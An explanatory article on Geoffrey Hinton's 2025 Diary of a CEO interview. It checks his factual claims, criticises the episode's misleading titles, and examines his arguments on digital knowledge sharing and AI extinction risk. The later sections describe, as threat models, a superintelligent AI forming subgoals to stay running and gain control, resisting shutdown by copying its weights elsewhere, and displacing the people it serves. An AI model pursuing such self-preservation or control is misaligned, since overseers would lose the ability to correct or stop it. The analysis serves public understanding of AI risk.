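# Geoffrey Hinton's 2025 interview on The Diary of a CEO: his arguments on AI takeover, digital minds and jobs

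## The interview, its title and its audience

On 16 June 2025, the British podcast The Diary of a CEO released a 90-minute interview with Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist newspapers often call the godfather of AI. Hinton, then 77, told the host, Steven Bartlett, that AI was already starting to take office jobs and might one day wipe out humanity. The producers titled the episode "Godfather of AI: I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!", which goes well beyond anything Hinton says in it.

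### Hinton, Bartlett and the show

Hinton became known for his work on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that learn by changing the strengths of their connections. Each strength is stored as a number called a weight. Hinton explains this to Bartlett in terms of votes. If one unit casts 2.4 votes for switching another unit on, and casts 2.5 after the network processes some data, the network has learned a little. Programs like ChatGPT learn in the same way, by adjusting an enormous number of weights.

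For decades most of the field thought this approach was a dead end. AI researchers in the 1970s and 1980s mostly wanted to build intelligence out of logic and explicit rules, and Hinton's alternative was close to heresy, according to National Academies' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). Hinton tells Bartlett that he pushed it for about 50 years, and that being unfashionable helped him recruit. So few good universities had a neural-network group that the best students who believed in the idea came to him. In 2012 he and two of those students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a network that broke the existing records for recognising objects in pictures. The three set up a company, DNNresearch, and auctioned it. Google won with a bid of $44 million, according to Fortune (2024). Hinton says he wanted several million dollars so that his son, who has learning difficulties, would never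 end up on the street. He had already taught an online course in the hope of making money, but it made none.

Hinton worked at Google from the age of 65 until he left in 2023 at 75. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. He also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible.

Bartlett, born in 1992, comes from marketing. He founded the social-media agency Social Chain and invests in start-ups on the BBC programme *Dragons' Den*. He began the podcast in 2017 as a diary of running a business and later turned to interviewing guests. The episodes are long, and he films them for YouTube. The show is among the most popular podcasts in the world. In 2024 the BBC World Service reviewed 23 of its health episodes and found potentially harmful claims in 15.

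### What they talked about

Transcripts of the interview are unofficial. The Singju Post's transcript sometimes names the wrong speaker. For example, it attributes some lines about a "deliberate suspension of disbelief" to Hinton, but they come from a clip of Elon Musk that Bartlett plays.

Early in the interview, Hinton separates two kinds of danger. Misuse risk is harm done by people who use AI for bad ends, and he thinks it accounts for most of the risks and all of the short-term ones. Takeover risk is that AI smarter than people takes control from them and perhaps kills them. It depends on superintelligence, meaning AI that is much smarter than people and better than them at almost everything, which did not exist when he spoke. He says he talks mainly about takeover because so many people doubt that it is a real risk.

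He first goes through the misuse risks one by one, starting with cyberattacks. Language models help criminals write convincing messages, and a program can do the tedious work of searching 100 million lines of code for known weaknesses. Some people whose judgement he trusts expect that by 2030 AI will invent kinds of attack that no person has thought of. Cyberattacks are one of the few risks that have changed how he lives. He has spread his own and his children's money across three Canadian banks because he thinks that if an attack brings one down, the other two will quickly become careful.

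Engineered viruses worry Hinton because creating them takes only "one crazy guy with a grudge", some molecular biology and a lot of AI. A small cult with a few million dollars might design a series of them. He is less worried about governments, which have to fear retaliation and the virus spreading to their own people.

Hinton describes election advertising that uses detailed personal data to persuade particular people not to vote. He suspects this was part of Musk's reason for seeking access to US government databases in 2025, but says he has only common sense to go on. The evidence for this item is the weakest on the list.

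Hinton also blames YouTube and Facebook for echo chambers. He argues that they earn more when people click, and people click on what makes them indignant, so the feeds drift towards the extreme. He worries that autonomous weapons, which decide for themselves whom to kill, will lead big countries to invade small ones more often, because losing robots instead of soldiers causes less protest at home. When Bartlett suggests that the danger is malfunction, Hinton replies that the problem exists even if the weapons work perfectly. Two days before the interview, a friend in Sussex had shown him a drone, costing less than £200, that followed him through the woods from about two metres away.

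Joblessness, the sixth item, fits awkwardly under misuse, as do the echo chambers, because a company that replaces its clerks or a website that maximises clicks is only trying to make money. Hinton wants to address this profit motive through "highly regulated capitalism", with rules that let companies profit only by doing things that are good for people in general.

The rest of the conversation is looser. Hinton explains why he came to think digital minds are superior to biological ones, argues that chatbots already have subjective experiences, and talks about his students, especially Sutskever, who became chief scientist at OpenAI. Hinton believes Sutskever left OpenAI over safety, but says he has no inside information. He also talks about his family, which includes the logician George Boole and the physicist Joan Hinton, who worked on the first atomic bomb and then moved to China.

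### The 1,200% and the military clause

Two of Hinton's factual statements are specific enough to check. The first is that cyberattacks rose between 2023 and 2024 "by about a factor of 12, 1,200%". The two figures don't quite match, because a twelvefold increase is a rise of 1,100%. The machine-written summary in Video Highlight's *Godfather of AI* misreports the figure as 12,200%.

Hinton gives no source for his figure on cyberattacks. The closest match comes from SlashNext, a company selling protection against phishing, which means tricking people into handing over passwords or money. In October 2023 SlashNext reported that malicious phishing emails had risen by 1,265% since the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Hinton himself immediately goes on to give phishing as the explanation. The match is only an inference from the size of the number, but if this is his source, he has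 the period wrong and has presented one vendor's count of emails as a count of cyberattacks.

Broader figures don't show a twelvefold rise. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 880,000 complaints in 2023 and about 860,000 in 2024, while reported losses rose by a third, to $16.6 billion. Complaints don't capture every attack, since most phishing emails fool nobody. Still, it is hard to see how attacks of every kind could multiply by twelve while the number of people reporting harm stayed flat. Hinton's underlying point that language models make phishing cheaper doesn't depend on the twelvefold figure.

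His second statement, that Europe's AI rules contain a clause exempting military uses, is more accurate. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A system that also has civilian uses stays under the Act for those uses. Hinton's conclusion that governments will regulate companies and people but not themselves is too sweeping, because the Act restricts how police may use live facial recognition in public places and its ban on social scoring covers public bodies. The military exemption also has a legal cause besides reluctance, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

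### The title and description against the transcript

The podcast listing for The Diary of a CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025) has a short description under the title, with several words in capitals. The transcript does not support most of the description.

The interview's title misrepresents what Hinton says in it. He never says that people have lost control. In his closing message he says there is "still a chance" of developing AI that won't want to take over, so "we should put enormous resources" into finding out how. He doesn't believe anyone will slow development down, and when he feels low he thinks "people are toast", but his appeal depends on the outcome being open. "I tried to warn them" is also misleading, since it suggests a long campaign that nobody heeded. By his own account, Hinton was slow to see the takeover risk, which other people saw 20 years ago and he recognised only in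 the last few years.

The description gives the chance of human extinction as a "real 20%". In the interview, Hinton tells Bartlett that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, then says he often gives 10 to 20%, a figure he calls "just gut". The producers used only the upper end of his range and left out that it was a guess.

The word "SILENCED" is the least defensible. Asked whether he could have talked about safety while at Google, Hinton says yes, and that Google encouraged him to stay, work on AI safety and do whatever he liked. He held back out of his own sense of propriety. "You kind of censor yourself" when you work for a big company, he says, because damaging it feels wrong. He adds that he wasn't cross with Google, which he thinks behaved responsibly in holding back its early chatbots. Employment does discourage candour, and Bartlett returns to this at the end when he mentions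 industry insiders who will speak only in private, but that is different from being silenced. Hinton had also been giving interviews about the dangers of AI for two years, so the description is wrong to say that he breaks his silence in this one.

His reasons for leaving Google come out more mixed than the usual story, too. In 2023 CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* had him leaving in order to talk about the technology's dangers, and Fortune later gave a similar account. To Bartlett he says that the main reason was age. He was 75, he wanted to retire, and he was making more mistakes when he programmed. The wish to speak freely, at a conference that *MIT Technology Review* was organising, decided only the exact timing. (The episode's opening trailer keeps the conference and cuts the retirement.)

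The producers also refer to "the deep REGRET he feels for helping create AI". Hinton says the danger "sort of takes the edge off" his life's work and makes him sad, but he does not feel particularly guilty, because 40 years ago nobody working on the feeble programs of the time expected such fast progress. The producers' claim has some basis elsewhere, since he told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that a part of him regretted his life's work. In this interview, the regret he voices is that he did not spend more time with his wife, who died of cancer, and with his children when they were small.

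The description is partly accurate. Hinton expects AI to be magnificent in healthcare and education, and he lists six threats, although "deadly" doesn't really fit unemployment, which is one of them.

After release, the YouTube version got a new title, "They Keep Silencing Me But I'm Trying to Warn Them!", as Video Highlight shows. The new title drops the false statement about lost control and gives more prominence to the false statement about silencing, which is now in the present tense, with an unnamed "they" doing the silencing.

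### Why the titles look like this

In *'The Diary of a CEO' host Steven Bartlett explains*, a Business Insider article, Bartlett credits the show's growth to tiny improvements, including A/B tests, in which his team shows viewers different titles or thumbnails and compares how many click. He said that ending a title with an exclamation mark raised the click-through rate by 0.2%, and changing thumbnails from green to red raised it by 1.4%. Both versions of the Hinton title end in an exclamation mark, or did until the guest's name was added after it.

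It isn't clear whether these are percentage points or relative increases. If YouTube shows a title ten million times and 5% of people click, an extra 0.2 percentage points would bring 20,000 more clicks, while a relative increase of 0.2% would bring 1,000.

In B&T's *The Diary Of A CEO Host Steven Bartlett Reveals the "1% Move"*, Bartlett describes pressing a trackpad under his thumb when a guest says something striking. His team turns those moments into ads with the help of AI, and the best-performing sentences become the ads' titles and thumbnails. Click-through rose from 1 or 2% to 20%, a much bigger number, but it is for Facebook ads and doesn't show how much a YouTube title gains from being alarming. The method at least starts from sentences that guests have spoken, which neither Hinton title does. According to the notes for The Colin & Samir Show's *How Diary of a CEO became YouTube's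 #1 Show*, the team also tests the episodes themselves, playing them to thousands of viewers before release, tracking their eye movements and cutting accordingly.

A year after the Hinton episode, Lee (2026), in *From credibility to clickbait*, reported criticism of this way of working from Matt Lakajev, founder of a business called Seven Figure Creators. He argues that people notice danger first, then things they recognise, then novelty, all before they think, so anyone who split-tests headlines for long enough ends up with "either World War III or porn". His example was a different episode, with a title in which the guest announces a world war, though the guest made no such announcement. Lakajev offers no data, but his theory fits the Hinton case fairly well, since "lost control" suggests danger and "Godfather of AI" is something people recognise.

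The tests YouTube offers its creators don't reward clicks alone. YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* explains that the company picks the winner by watch time, so a title that attracts people and then disappoints them should lose. This protects viewers from boring videos better than from misleading titles, because someone who clicks on the claim that control is already lost, finds Hinton absorbing and stays for an hour still counts in the title's favour. Hinton makes much the same complaint about YouTube in the interview, when he says that the profit motive means showing people "whatever will make them click".

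The loud title can still be defended, given what Hinton wants from his audience. He says ordinary people can do little except press their governments to force the big companies to work on safety. That takes a lot of people, most of whom would never open a technical paper. Bartlett says politicians and company founders talk to him about the show, so the audience may also include some of the people they would be pressing. If a red thumbnail brings in another half a million viewers who then hear what Hinton thinks, the exaggeration has done little harm.

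People who see only the title must far outnumber those who watch, and it tells them that the matter is settled, which gives them little reason to write to a member of parliament. It also isn't obvious that Hinton needed an alarming title to draw viewers. His talk "Will AI outsmart human intelligence?" was the most-watched talk of 2025 on the Royal Institution's YouTube channel, according to *Ri Wrapped 2025* (Royal Institution, 2025). The two channels have very different audiences, so this doesn't measure what alarm adds, but a plain question with his name on it was enough to reach the top of that channel. Hinton has also kept making his case in other ways. In October 2026, he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'We're creating alien beings'*.

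### How many people watched, and what the press took from it

In late August 2025, ten weeks after release, the YouTube page of The Diary Of A CEO (2025) showed 9.21 million views and 208,303 likes. Podex's *Godfather of AI*, a page of self-help lessons drawn from the episode, gives a figure of 12.0 million views by May 2026. Podex is not a reliable source, since the page opens with a quotation from Hinton that he never says in the interview, but the number is plausible. If it is right, about three quarters of those views came in the first ten weeks.

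Under the rule in force for both of those counts, a view required a person to start the video and playback to last beyond a minimum time, as PPC Land explains. Somebody who watched twice could therefore count twice, and a view did not mean that the person had listened to the end. The public total also includes some advertising plays, according to YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted*. It excludes people who heard the episode in a podcast app. Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has counted a view from the first frame, including when a video starts by itself on the home page, and it now calls the old measure an "engaged view" (YouTube, 2026). Later figures are therefore not directly comparable with the 12 million.

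Within the first week, Business Insider, Fortune, Business Standard, the Canadian broadcaster CTV and the legal trade press reported on the interview. Hinton's remark that paralegals won't be needed for very long was directly relevant to the legal press. All these reports covered what he said about jobs, but they are too few and too similar to show whether coverage as a whole led with jobs or with extinction.

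Summaries aimed at viewers tend to emphasize jobs. Video Highlight begins with careers and plumbing, probably because the trailer does, and Podex promises readers "Not doomerism — positioning". The interview itself spends roughly ten minutes mainly on takeover and about the same mainly on work, going by the chapter marks in the podcast listing. When Bartlett asked at the end for the biggest threat to human happiness, Hinton chose joblessness. He called large-scale job displacement "definitely more probable than not", which he would not say of extinction.

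## Why Hinton thinks digital intelligence will surpass biological intelligence

Hinton's fear of an AI takeover grew partly out of his work near the end of his time at Google, when he was looking for ways to run large language models on analog hardware to save energy. Analog hardware computes with continuous physical quantities such as voltages and can use much less energy than digital chips. The work made him realise how big an advantage digital machines have in sharing what they learn. Two of them can hold exactly the same neural network, so they can pool their learning by exchanging numbers, which analog machines and brains can't do.

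He tells The Diary Of A CEO that he realised this over "a eureka month or two", around the time ChatGPT came out. Google had similar chatbots about a year earlier, and one of its systems, PaLM, had explained why a joke was funny, which Hinton had long regarded as a sign of real understanding. In a call that Nobel Prize Outreach (2024) recorded on the night he won, he says that linguists who follow Noam Chomsky think it is "complete nonsense" to say these models understand anything, and that these linguists are wrong. His argument about sharing doesn't depend on whether the models understand anything, because it concerns how machines pass knowledge to one another. He also described this digital advantage in an earlier interview, University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*.

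### How copies of a network pool what they learn

Start with K identical copies of a network. Each copy trains on a different part of the internet and adjusts its weights to predict that part better. The copies then replace their weights with the average:

w = (1/K) Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is copy k's value for a given weight, and Σ means adding over all K copies. The same formula applies to every weight in the network. The copies are then identical again, each having learned something from all the data, and the next round can begin. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) developed this into a method for training one network across many phones, in which phones with more data count for more in the sum.

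In Hinton's example, one copy raises a weight from 2.4 to 2.5. If a second copy leaves it at 2.4, averaging gives both copies a weight of (2.5 + 2.4)/2 = 2.45, which keeps half of the first copy's change. If only one copy in a thousand made the change, the weight would end at 2.4001. The fewer copies that make a change, the more averaging dilutes it. The claim that each copy gains everything the others have learned is therefore a bit too simple, though many rounds of training can reinforce a change that starts out small.

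For a single training step, averaging weights is the same as averaging gradients. A gradient tells a network how its error would change if each weight went up slightly, and the network moves its weights the opposite way. From a shared start w₀, copy k moves to wₖ = w₀ − ηgₖ, where gₖ is its gradient and η sets the size of the step. The average is then

(1/K) Σ (w₀ − ηgₖ) = w₀ − η · (1/K) Σ gₖ

The right-hand side is one step along the average gradient. Hinton is describing what engineers call data-parallel training, which is already a standard way to train large models. The equality fails after a second step, because each copy computes that step's gradient from slightly different weights.

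### Billions, or a hundred billion

Hinton says that a sentence contains about 100 bits of information and that people exchange perhaps 10 bits a second, while digital copies exchange "trillions of bits a second". He concludes that the copies are billions of times better at sharing information, although his figures imply a ratio of at least 100 billion.

Published measurements support Hinton's figures for humans. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements of how fast people take in or act on information, from typing to memorising packs of cards, and found rates of about 10 bits a second. A fast typist produces ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. By the same reckoning, a 20-word sentence carries about 100 bits, which is Hinton's figure. Some rates in their table are higher, at 39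 bits a second for speech across 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading, but a factor of four hardly affects the comparison with machines. They also estimate that someone who memorised at full speed, day and night, for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. A link carrying a trillion bits a second could send that in about 0.03 seconds.

Hinton's figure for machines is less well supported. Links between neighbouring chips inside a data centre do reach trillions of bits a second, but links between data centres are slower. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) gives 198 billion bits a second for simulated conventional training spread over eight sites. That is about 20 billion times the human rate, so Hinton's "billions" is more accurate than the figures he derives it from.

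A larger problem is that the two rates measure different things. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10 bits count only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, so hitting the same key harder adds nothing. The machine rate counts every bit transmitted, useful or not. A high-quality YouTube stream carries roughly 8 million bits a second, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. If raw bits counted, someone watching Hinton on YouTube would be learning from him 800,000 times faster than the 10 bits a second he thinks possible.

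### Mortal computation and teaching

In his 2022 paper "The Forward-Forward Algorithm", Hinton called the alternative to digital computing "mortal computation". In this kind of computing, learned knowledge works only in the hardware that learned it. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, quotes the paper's explanation that such a computation "dies with the hardware".

Analog computation causes both the energy saving and the mortality. An analog chip can multiply by letting a voltage drive a current through a component, which takes very little power, but no two components behave exactly alike. A network can learn to work with the quirks of one chip, but its weights will then be wrong for another. The usual learning method, backpropagation, works poorly on such chips because it sends errors backwards through the network and requires exact knowledge of what each unit computed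 on the forward pass.

Hinton's algorithm avoids the backward pass by running the network forwards twice, once on real data and once on false data. Each layer adjusts its own weights so that its activity, measured as the sum of the squares of its units' outputs, is high for the real data and low for the false. No layer needs information about how the others work. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) notes that part of the motivation was biological, since there is no convincing evidence that the cortex sends errors backwards. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) presents a related method as promising for analog chips and accepts the same drawback, that the knowledge disappears when the device fails.

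Hinton tells Bartlett that a complete list of the connection strengths in Bartlett's brain would be useless to Hinton, because Hinton's neurons work slightly differently and have different connections. When a person dies, the knowledge in those connections is lost. A digital network can survive the destruction of its machines as long as somebody has kept its connection strengths, or weights, and can build hardware that follows the same instructions. Hinton calls this immortality, "but it's only for digital things", though whoever owns the weights can still delete them.

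People therefore have to pass on knowledge through behaviour, mostly by talking. In Hinton's account, which he calls simplistic but roughly right, a listener's brain keeps predicting the next word and adjusts its connections when the prediction fails. The listener learns almost nothing from "fish and chips", but "fish and cucumber" makes them wonder. Information theory measures this surprise in bits as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the listener gave the word. If the listener gave "chips" a 90% probability and "cucumber" one chance in 10,000, "chips" carries 0.15 bits and "cucumber" about 13.

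Distillation, which Hinton worked on at Google, is close to this kind of teaching. A student network learns to imitate a teacher network's outputs without copying its weights, so the two can differ in size and design. Engineers use it mainly to transfer a large network's knowledge to a smaller one. The student network has one advantage over a human pupil, because its teacher can share the probability it gives to every possible next word, while a person says only the word they chose. Even so, distillation transfers a whole network's knowledge much more slowly than copying the weights does.

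### How well the argument survives testing

Averaging two networks' weights works only if the networks started from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 examples. When both networks in a pair had started from the same random weights, the averaged network did better on the full data than either original, but when they had started from different weights, it did far worse than both.

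The reason is that a network's internal units have no fixed order. If one network uses its first unit to detect ears and its second to detect whiskers, and another does the reverse, averaging them produces two units that each mix ears with whiskers. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) tried to fix this by reordering one network's units to match the other's before averaging. On two simple image collections, they could merge separately trained networks with no loss, though the harder collection required wide enough networks. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, reordering removed only 67% of the damage from averaging. They also merged two networks trained on different, unbalanced portions of the same data, but the result performed worse than one network trained on everything. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) reports further problems with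 the standard method for merging more than two networks.

This limits Hinton's argument but doesn't refute it, because he is talking about clones, which by definition share a design and a starting point. It does mean that not all digital models can share what they learn directly. Models from two rival companies can't simply average their weights, and have to learn from each other's outputs, as people do.

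The bandwidth comparison has a bigger problem, because it counts bits sent rather than facts learned. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) let eight copies of a language model train separately for 500 steps between exchanges, instead of exchanging after every step. That cut communication by a factor of 500. The model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next word, was 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of copies that synchronised constantly. In the 2026 version that Douillard describes, simulated traffic between eight data centres falls from 198 billion to 0.84 billion bits a second. In separate tests with real models, average accuracy was 64.1%, against 64.4% for conventional training. If more than 99% of the bits can be removed with so little effect, the number of bits is a poor measure of how much the copies are learning from one another.

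In the 2023 experiments, pooling what the copies learned mainly saved time. A single copy that worked through the same amount of text as all eight took eight times as long, but it reached a perplexity of 14.72, compared with 15.02 for the eight together (lower is better). Using 64 copies and eight times as much text improved the score only to 14.96, although a network of 150 million weights may have had little room left to learn. These results weaken any argument that being "billions of times better at sharing" gives digital intelligence a similar advantage in knowledge.

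On the other hand, they make Hinton's picture easier to realise. If copies need to exchange so little, they don't have to sit in one building. Douillard's team trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 billion bits a second. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), copies can drop out and rejoin while the rest carry on. The method also improves on plain averaging by treating the copies' average change as a direction and building up momentum along it. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) goes further and lets copies stay slightly different, without ever synchronising exactly. Another method, described by From, Nielsen and colleagues in *DeToNATION* (2026), got results similar to full synchronisation and ran substantially faster. However, *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) finds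 that less frequent exchange makes the combined update worse.

Another objection is that the chatbots people use don't usually work this way. Copies of one model can hold millions of conversations at once, but their weights normally stay fixed, so what one copy learns from a user doesn't reach the others. A company may use the conversations in a later round of training, which spreads the lesson after a delay. This objection, too, only qualifies the argument, because McMahan and colleagues designed their method for phones that learn from their owners, and a company that wanted its products to pool experience while in use could start with it.

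Brains use much less energy than digital AI. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) adopts the textbook figure of about 20 watts for a brain, which comes to some 5 megawatt-hours over 30 years. One high-end AI chip drawing 700 watts uses that much in about ten months, and large training runs need thousands of chips. Hinton knows this well, having worked on the problem, and it limits how many copies anyone can afford to run more than how much knowledge each copy can hold. *Mortal Computation* (2023) goes further, suggesting that general AI may need hardware and software that are inseparable, as in living things. If so, Hinton would be wrong to favor digital intelligence, but AI has advanced a long way on ordinary digital chips since that paper.

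The strongest objection is about data. A teenager has heard perhaps a hundred million words, while large language models train on trillions. Sharing makes up for slow learning by adding experience, so it works only while there is more experience to add. It also spreads only what some copy has already learned. Hinton admits in the interview that training on human data might somehow keep AI from becoming much smarter than humans. Chess and Go programs escaped that limit by playing against themselves, and something similar is possible wherever a computer can check the answer. In other fields, weight averaging is a good reason to expect AI to know more than any person, but a weaker reason to expect it to think better.

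### The compost heap and the atom bomb

Hinton separately argues that digital intelligence will be better at thinking. Before GPT-4 could search the web, he asked it why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. Its answer was that the time and energy scales are very different, but both are chain reactions. A hotter heap generates heat faster, and a bomb with more neutrons generates neutrons faster. Both roughly follow dx/dt = rx, where x is the heat or the number of neutrons and r is the rate of growth, which is far larger for the bomb.

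Hinton believes GPT-4 found the analogy between compost heaps and atom bombs during training because it was short of space. By his figures, it had about a trillion connections, against 100 trillion in a brain, and had to hold thousands of times more knowledge than a person. Each connection would then have to hold hundreds of thousands of times as much knowledge as one in a brain. Storing the idea of a chain reaction once, along with how heaps and bombs differ, takes less room than storing each separately. A system that compresses knowledge this much should find analogies nobody has noticed. Since Hinton thinks much of creativity is seeing strange analogies, he expects AI to become much more creative than people.

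Zheng and Meister's estimates fit the contrast surprisingly well. They estimate that the brain can store no more than 50 terabytes, about 10,000 times what it ever needs to hold, so it can use its storage inefficiently. Networks also discover structure that nobody gave them. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, points out that language models start without anything like a dictionary and learn to represent meanings by predicting words.

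But a network can also save space by dropping rare facts or blurring them together, so compression makes analogies more likely but doesn't guarantee them. The count of connections is also rough, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size and a weight in a program is not equivalent to a synapse. The anecdote proves little, because Hinton told GPT-4 in his question that there was a likeness to find, and the comparison may have been in its training text. Useful analogies that no one had asked for would be much stronger evidence.

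### Prisms and pink elephants

Hinton also tells Bartlett that chatbots which handle images as well as text already have subjective experiences. His argument that digital intelligence is superior doesn't depend on this claim, since networks can average their weights whether or not they feel anything.

Hinton starts with a person who has taken drugs and reports seeing little pink elephants. He thinks the person is saying that their perception has gone wrong and describing what would have to be out there for it to be right, not reporting on elephants in an inner theatre. He then imagines a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. Somebody puts a prism in front of the lens, and the chatbot points to one side of an object. When told about the prism, it says that the object is straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience of the object being to one side. Hinton says the chatbot is using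 the words "subjective experience" exactly as people do.

The main objection is that a machine could use the words correctly without having the experience. It could detect a fault in its camera, work out what scene would have produced the picture and report it, all without feeling anything. Philosophers call the felt side of experience phenomenal consciousness, and Hinton's translation of the drug-taker's report leaves it out. He would reply that there is nothing to leave out, but the prism example can't show that because it assumes his theory of the mind is correct.

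In his other thought experiment, Hinton imagines replacing a brain's cells one at a time with tiny devices that behave identically, and asks when consciousness would stop. If it never would, consciousness doesn't require living cells. This is a serious argument that machines could be conscious, but the replacement produces a working copy of a human brain, and a chatbot is organised very differently.

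Kleiner uses Hinton's idea of mortal computation to question whether chatbots are conscious. He argues that if consciousness is a computation, and some conscious animal can't run computer programs, then consciousness must be a mortal computation, whereas today's AI runs immortal ones. The proof depends heavily on its definitions, under which anything that performs a program's computation must also be able to perform a computer chip's basic instructions. Kleiner allows that digital machines might still realise a mortal computation, so his conclusion is only an "initial reason" to doubt that current AI is conscious.

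## Why Hinton thinks AI could wipe people out

A machine can be better than people at learning without being any danger to them. To get from superior learning to extinction, Hinton needs five more claims, which he makes at different points in the interview:

1. People will probably build superintelligence, by his guess within 10 to 20 years.
2. If a superintelligence wanted to get rid of people, they could not stop it.
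3. Safety therefore depends on its never wanting to.
4. Nobody knows whether people can build an AI that never wants to.
5. Competition between companies and between countries will prevent a slowdown, so nobody can count on extra time to find out.

These premises support Hinton's conclusion that the risk of extinction is serious and that research on premise 4 is urgent. They don't make extinction certain.

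Hinton is unsure when AI will become smarter than people. In May 2023 he predicted 5 to 20 years, without much confidence, and he says on The Diary Of A CEO that it could still take 50. He is much surer that such an AI could wipe people out. When pressed on how, he suggests something biological, because a virus wouldn't affect the AI, but he thinks there are so many possible ways that it's "not worth speculating". Switching off the machine it runs on may not stop it, because copies of its weights can run elsewhere.

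Hinton also weakens premise 2 by conceding that an AI that took over would need people for a while to run the power stations. He expects machines to lag behind people at physical work for a long time, so by his own account even a hostile superintelligence might have a reason to keep people alive for years.

Hinton says almost nothing in the interview about why an AI would want to remove people. He talks about it "deciding it doesn't need us", but people don't usually destroy everything they don't need. He gave a reason in August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, where he argued that any capable AI will form two subgoals, to keep existing and to gain more control, because both help with almost any task. An AI running a company can't do the job if somebody shuts it down, and can do it better with more money and wider permissions. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. It explains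 how an AI could come to resist people without hating them, but not whether the subgoal of gaining control would be strong enough to override what its developers taught it.

### The chicken, the tiger, the baby and the boss

Hinton says that anyone who wants to know what life is like for a species that isn't the most intelligent should "ask a chicken". The comparison fits premise 2, because people decide nearly everything about a chicken's life for reasons it can't understand. But it is a poor guide to extinction, because chickens are the most numerous birds on earth. People keep so many because they are useful, and a superintelligence might have no use for people. Engineers also choose how to train an AI, whereas chickens had no influence on how humans turned out.

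Hinton's tiger cub analogy is about strength rather than intelligence. A cub is cuddly and easy to handle, but its owner needs to be sure that it won't want to kill anyone when it grows up. This is a good argument for making sure of this while AI is still weak, and a good answer to people who judge the risk by today's chatbots. But the analogy doesn't show that nobody could resist a more intelligent AI, because strength is the wrong stand-in for intelligence. Zoos hold adult tigers safely because the keepers are cleverer than the tigers. Hinton himself mentions another difference, which is that everybody knows a tiger's innate drives but nobody knows what a future AI will want.

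Hinton's one example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. Evolution made the sound of crying unbearable to mothers, so babies get what they need. The example shows that such an arrangement is possible. Bartlett objects that "not all mothers" respond this way, and Hinton agrees that bad things happen when the instinct fails. "Control" is also too strong a word, since a mother decides where the baby lives and what it eats. And babies outgrow their dependence, but people would have to depend on the machine's goodwill forever.

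Hinton's last analogy is a dim chief executive, probably the previous one's son, whose brilliant assistant makes all his suggestions work. He feels in charge and everything goes well until she thinks, "why do we need him?" A real assistant would face a board, employment law and colleagues, and Hinton doesn't say what would restrain an AI. The executive had already lost control while things were going well. People might lose control of AI the same way, because they are comfortable, and never notice. That outcome is different from extinction and probably easier to reach.

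### What the 10 to 20% refers to

Hinton places himself between Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky. LeCun, once his postdoctoral researcher and later the founder of Meta's AI research lab, expects people to stay in control because they will build AI to be obedient. Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger since the early 2000s, expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Hinton calls both positions extreme and says he doesn't know where between them the truth lies. He bases his estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes people out only on the thought that people still make these systems and "we're pretty ingenious".

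The premises make it possible to see what that number implies. The chance of extinction is roughly

P(built) × P(wants to remove people, if built) × P(succeeds, if it wants to)

Premise 2 implies that the last term is close to 1. If the first term is 90%, an overall risk of 10 to 20% means an 11 to 22% chance that a superintelligence would want to remove people. That is fairly optimistic, given that Hinton says in the same interview that making AI safe "might be hopeless".

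Hinton's estimates of the risk from AI hardly changed before and after June 2025, but the outcome he was estimating did. In 2024 he said his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but he lowered it to 10 to 20% out of respect for people who were less worried. That December, on BBC radio, he gave 10 to 20% for extinction within 30 years. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in April 2025 he gave the same range for AI "taking over", called it a "wild guess", and said most experts could agree only on a figure between 1% and 99%. Two months later he told Bartlett it was the chance that AI will "wipe us out". By October 2026 he was still giving 10 to 20%, for extinction in the coming decades.

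Giving takeover and extinction the same probability makes sense only if nearly every takeover would end in extinction, and the chief executive story suggests that Hinton doesn't believe that. He also gives no time span, which matters because a 20% risk spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.7% a year, but over ten years it is about 2.2% a year. He doesn't say whether the estimate assumes today's level of safety research or the much greater effort he asks for.

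Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it is wrong to ask for the odds of disaster as if they were fixed, because the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. Hinton would probably agree, since he wants his number to make people change the odds.

### Huang, LeCun and Yudkowsky

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that his 10 to 20% estimate was "not grounded on science". (Hinton's best-known failed forecast, about radiologists, concerns jobs.) According to Constantin, Hinton replied in a *Guardian* interview in October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said that if somebody told you a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, "you wouldn't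 get on the bus".

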